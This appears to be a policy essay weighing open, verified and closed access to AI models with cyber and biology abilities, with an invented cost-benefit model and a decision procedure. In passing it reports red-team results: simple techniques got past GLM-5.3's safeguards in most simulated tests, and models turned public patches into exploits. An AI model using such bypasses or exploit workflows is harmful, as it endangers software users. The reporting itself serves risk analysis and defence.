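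The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists other advantages of open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can run them privately, adapt them and rely on a version that nobody can change or withdraw. Defenders who lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks in June would have valued a model that nobody could withdraw.

Openness also increases competition. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. It also describes investors' fear that cheap open models will destroy the leading companies' profit margins. Those companies therefore have a commercial reason to emphasise the dangers of open models. The dangers may still be real, but independent tests are better evidence of them than a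 competitor's tests.

Critics of restricted access also object that it concentrates power in whoever draws up the list of users. Shevlane replies that people who download a model can use it but have no say in how others use it, so openness doesn't give the public control over the technology. Shevlane adds that wide availability can mostly help those who are already powerful. For example, anyone can buy handcuffs, but they are more useful to the police, who have the authority to make arrests.

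To address concentrated power, Shevlane proposes putting access decisions under public rules, or having a central body host many developers' models and decide who may use them. These are good proposals in principle, but nobody has built such a body, and the US government keeps its criteria for trusted partners secret, so concentrated power remains a serious objection for now.

It is harder to judge how much damage open access would do. Nathan Lambert, the researcher who had called Fable's hidden limits "appalling", argued in October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of much change. A few weeks later, a wave of critical vulnerabilities appeared in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models &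 cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

Even if GLM-5.3 turns out to have done little damage, that is weaker evidence than Lambert suggests of the damage a leak in April would have done. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, Anthropic's partners had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability to find flaws before most of those repairs were made.

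### The case for verified access

The wording of a dual-use request doesn't reveal its purpose, so *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that developers refuse such requests by default and let users unlock categories of knowledge by proving their identity or credentials. In biology, basic facts would stay open to everyone, protocols for editing genes might require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. An attacker who split a harmful question into several innocent-looking ones would then need credentials for those too.

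If a developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, honest users are no worse off, because those who decline to verify get the refusal they would have received anyway. Wybitul adds that this need not reduce safety, provided the checks are strict enough to deter nearly all attackers. Such checks are hard to build, because attackers can rent, steal or patiently build a verified identity.

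Verification burdens users when it covers requests the model currently answers. Wybitul estimates that requiring it for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries, and that an identity check costs less than $2 per user. Both figures understate the burden, because the affected queries would come mostly from biologists, and $2 doesn't pay for anyone to judge whether a laboratory's work is legitimate.

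*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends a more ambitious goal called "differential access", which means arranging access so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Besides keeping attackers out, the developer may need to offer defenders early access, funding or technical help, because many of them lack the money or skills to use a new tool.

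The report describes three approaches, which correspond roughly to open, verified and closed access:

- Promote access suits low-risk capabilities, which the developer actively encourages defenders to adopt.
- Manage access suits medium-risk capabilities, with more freedom for defenders who are both careful and important to others' security.
- Deny by default suits the highest-risk capabilities, which only a few defenders receive.

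To choose between open, verified and closed access, a developer first rates the model's hacking skills in several areas from 0 (none) to 6 (equal to a well-resourced state's). The highest rating becomes the overall rating, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is treated as a 5. The developer then sets a goal, such as fewer flaws in open-source software, and looks for the defenders best able to achieve it.

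The report acknowledges that tiers are complicated to run, can delay legitimate defenders and may widen the gap between rich and poor organisations. One remedy is to give priority to software suppliers and security firms whose work protects many others.

### The case for closed access

Closed access makes most sense when a single misuse could be catastrophic and a few defenders can protect everyone else. For example, a browser maker can use a restricted model to fix flaws for hundreds of millions of people who will never use the model themselves.

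*Asymmetry by Design* reserves this approach for extreme cases, such as a system that gives a small criminal group the skills of a state. Even then, it advises developers to look for ways to help defenders. In one scheme, the operator keeps the system to itself and runs simulated state-level attacks for other organisations. A hospital, for example, would get a list of its weaknesses without access to the model that found them.

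The main danger of closing access to a capability is what the report calls an "offensive overhang". Attackers may steal the model, build their own or use an open-weight one that is almost as good, while most defenders have had no chance to prepare. Closed access also concentrates power more than the alternatives, and a leak like the one reported for Mythos Preview can defeat it.

### An invented example with numbers

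The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 100,000 legitimate users would each gain $1,000 from a capability, and 100 attackers would each use it to do $1 million of harm. Verification costs $100 for each verified user, admits 60% of the legitimate users and lets through 10% of the attackers.

Some of the harm might happen anyway, because attackers can use another model. Let s be the share that would. The added harm, D, is what remains:

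D = (1 − s) × A × H

where A is the number of attackers and H is the harm each one does. The net benefits are

Open = N × b − D

Verified = u × N × (b − c) − v × D

Closed = 0

where N is the number of legitimate users, b is the benefit to each, c is the cost of verification, u is the share of legitimate users it admits and v is the share of attackers it lets through.

If attackers have no substitute, D is $100 million. Open access gains $100 million and loses $100 million, for a net benefit of $0. Verified access gains 60,000 × $900 = $54 million and loses $10 million, for a net benefit of $44 million. If half the harm would happen anyway, open access nets $50 million and verified access $49 million.

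Open and verified access are equally good when

D = N × [b − u × (b − c)] / (1 − v) = $46 million / 0.9 ≈ $51.1 million

This happens when about 49% of the harm would occur anyway. Verified access stops being better than closed access when D reaches $54 million / 0.1 = $540 million. In this example, open access is best if the added harm is below about $51 million, verified access if it is between $51 million and $540 million, and closed access if it is higher.

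The example assumes all users are alike, and that assumption can matter more than the exact size of D. Suppose half the harm would happen anyway, and the 60% who pass verification include the big software suppliers and account for 80% of the benefit. Verified access would then net $69 million, well ahead of open access. If those who pass account for only 40% of the benefit, because the most useful defenders are volunteers who can't meet the requirements, verified access would net $29 million.

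Similarly, the few attackers who get through may be the most skilled, since they fooled the checks. If they accounted for half of the added harm, the net benefit of verified access would also fall from $49 million to $29 million.

### Adding a small chance of catastrophe

Now suppose half the ordinary harm would happen anyway, but each attacker who gets the model also has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe that would not otherwise occur. On average, that adds $1 million of harm per attacker.

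| Assumption | Open | Verified | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers have no substitute | $0 | $44 million | $0 |
| Half the harm would happen anyway | $50 million | $49 million | $0 |
| The same, plus a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per attacker | −$50 million | $39 million | $0 |
| The same, with a one-in-100,000 chance | −$950 million | −$51 million | $0 |

Open access is narrowly the best option until the chance of catastrophe per attacker exceeds about one in 90 million. Verified access is then best until the chance reaches about one in 200,000, when closed access becomes the best option.

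Nobody can measure probabilities this small, so the calculation can't settle whether access to a real capability in biology should be verified or closed. It does show that estimates of everyday benefit and harm hardly affect the choice once a catastrophe is plausible. The useful evidence is then about whether the model would bring an attacker closer to causing one.

### How long a restriction lasts

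A restriction on a closed model is useful only until attackers can download an equivalent model. In October, Barry estimated how long that takes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's index combines the results of many hacking tests. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, matched the index scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

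Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind this estimate. GLM-5.3 scored 160. GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both from April, scored 162 and 165. Some scores come from only a few tests, so small differences mean little.

The lag of six to seven months is measured back from October, but Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. Measuring from the release gives a lag of about four to six months, which is closer to how long a developer can expect a restriction to last.

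AISI's tests give similar results. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 closely matched older closed models on short hacking tasks and matched them less closely on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a newer comparison on three simulated networks with stronger defences.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
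|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, combined index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6–7 months, counted from October |
| AISI, newer simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (parameters released November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

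AISI measured that open models lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its latest result suggests the lag has held roughly steady since July, even though closed models made an unusually large jump in the spring.

Forecasts of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones can be badly wrong. Anthropic predicted that a downloadable model comparable to Mythos Preview would take 6 to 12 months to arrive, but the first appeared less than three months later. The lag in general ability is also a poor substitute for the lag in hacking ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the general lag at only 93 days on 3 December.

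Once such a model is available, its own safeguards offer little protection. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cost won't deter attackers either. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model.

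Restricting the newest abilities still delays attackers, because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 171 on Epoch's index, well above GLM-5.3. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that the argument over restricting Mythos no longer matters. Still, each restriction should have a review date.

The invented example shows why. Suppose its figures are annual, attackers have no substitute for the first five months, and an open-weight model then makes all the harm possible anyway. After that point, open access is worth $100 million a year and verified access only $54 million, because verification keeps out honest users without stopping anyone else. Over the whole year the results are:

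- open access throughout: about $58 million
- verified access throughout: about $50 million
- verified access for five months, then open access: about $77 million

A developer that never lifts its restriction does worse here than one that never imposed it.

### What a few months are worth in cybersecurity

A head start helps in cybersecurity because defenders can remove flaws before attackers look for them. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Many of the bugs fixed in April may never have been exploitable, but the total is still about 14 times the usual monthly rate.

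Organisations that repair flaws slowly gain much less, and help with repairs might be worth more to them than a longer restriction.

Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, then target people who haven't installed it. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches into working exploits on its own. Defenders had some protection as long as few attackers had a model that could do this.

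In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each new version of Firefox came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer, at a cost of about $1,000 per version. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, while Firefox now sends out updates weekly.

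The attack was harder than these figures suggest. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preparation. Attacking the latest versions also required a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed. But an attacker who had already done the preparation could have repeated the attack cheaply.

A delay is therefore most useful if defenders find flaws, publish the repairs and get them installed before attackers have a comparable model. If repairs are published later, defenders have to install them before attackers exploit the flaws. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while selected security partners used the model under controlled conditions, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks may be enough to test a company's most important systems,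 but many organisations need longer than that just to install the resulting patches.

### What a few months are worth in biology

Waiting five months to publish a model's parameters doesn't make people less vulnerable to a virus. If publication added a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year, the delay would avoid about 0.04 percentage points of risk, which is only about 4% of the total over ten years.

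The lag before a model becomes freely available is more useful if people spend it building protections that last. Shevlane mentions screening the orders placed with companies that print DNA, and proposals to build locks into the printing machines. Better screening would make it harder to turn a model's advice into a real pathogen, even after the model became freely available. Faster disease testing and vaccine production would also reduce the damage. Most of this takes years, so a lag of a few months is a much weaker protection in biology than in cybersecurity.

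This makes a lasting restriction more valuable in biology, but also harder to maintain. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests in which the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks.

A model's willingness to answer doesn't prove that its answers would help someone make a weapon. There are fewer public measurements of the lag in biology than in hacking, and AISI warns against inferring a lag in other fields from its hacking results. A developer deciding whether to open a biological capability needs to test open-weight models on the hardest steps an attacker would face.

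Developers of open-weight models can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by changing what they train it on. This approach doesn't depend on controlling access. It is difficult to do precisely, and later training can put the knowledge back, but it is one of the few protections that come with the downloaded model.

Restricting too much of biology would also hinder legitimate research. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists use language models widely for reading the literature, writing and programming. A restriction limited to the most dangerous steps in virology would leave nearly all of that work unaffected.

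### A procedure for choosing

A developer, or an official reviewing its decision, can work through these questions in order:

1. What exactly is the task? Searching code for flaws and writing exploits need separate decisions, as do explaining how a virus spreads and making it spread faster.
2. Can attackers already get equivalent help? Testers should give the best open-weight models the same tasks, with the same time and budget. If they succeed about as often, open the capability through the company's service.
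3. Could one misuse kill large numbers of people or cause damage that nobody can repair? If so, and the model might give an attacker substantial help, start with closed access.
4. Can defenders get the result without the capability? A patch or a test report may provide most of the benefit at much lower risk.
5. Can verification tell honest users from attackers? Estimate how much of the benefit goes to people who would pass, and how much harm the attackers who pass could do. If verification comes out ahead, use it.
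6. How long will the restriction last, and what will defenders do in that time? Set a review date no later than the expected arrival of an equivalent open-weight model.
7. Should anyone be able to download the model? Decide this last, because it is the only choice the developer can't reverse.

The answers will change, so the developer should decide in advance what evidence would justify wider access and what would justify restricting it again.

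| Change | Evidence for it | Evidence for reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed to verified | A pilot with a few users has had no serious leak, tests show that monitoring detects misuse by approved accounts, and many defenders have a use for the capability | Theft of the model, or misuse by approved users that monitoring missed |
| Verified to open, through a service | Open-weight models do as well on the same tasks, or defenders have installed repairs for most of the serious flaws the model can find | A new version gives attackers help that open-weight models can't |
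| Open service to downloadable model | Months of public use have revealed no serious misuse, and the model adds little to existing open-weight models even after testers remove its refusals and train it further | None that would help, because copies remain in circulation |

In biology, the developer should ask for stronger evidence before each change, and a month without a known incident should count for very little. Someone other than the developer should run the comparison with open-weight models, because the developer may profit from either result. Publishing the criteria would partly answer the objection about concentrated power, since excluded users could see what would have to change for them to gain access.

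The hacking ability of Mythos 5 is now a candidate for wider access under this procedure, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, performed comparably on AISI's three newer simulated networks. Anthropic would first need to check that the two models are also comparable at exploiting difficult targets such as browsers. It could keep the stronger abilities of Mythos 5.2 for verified users in the meantime. No comparable public evidence exists for advanced virology, so access there should stay limited to a few closely supervised institutions.
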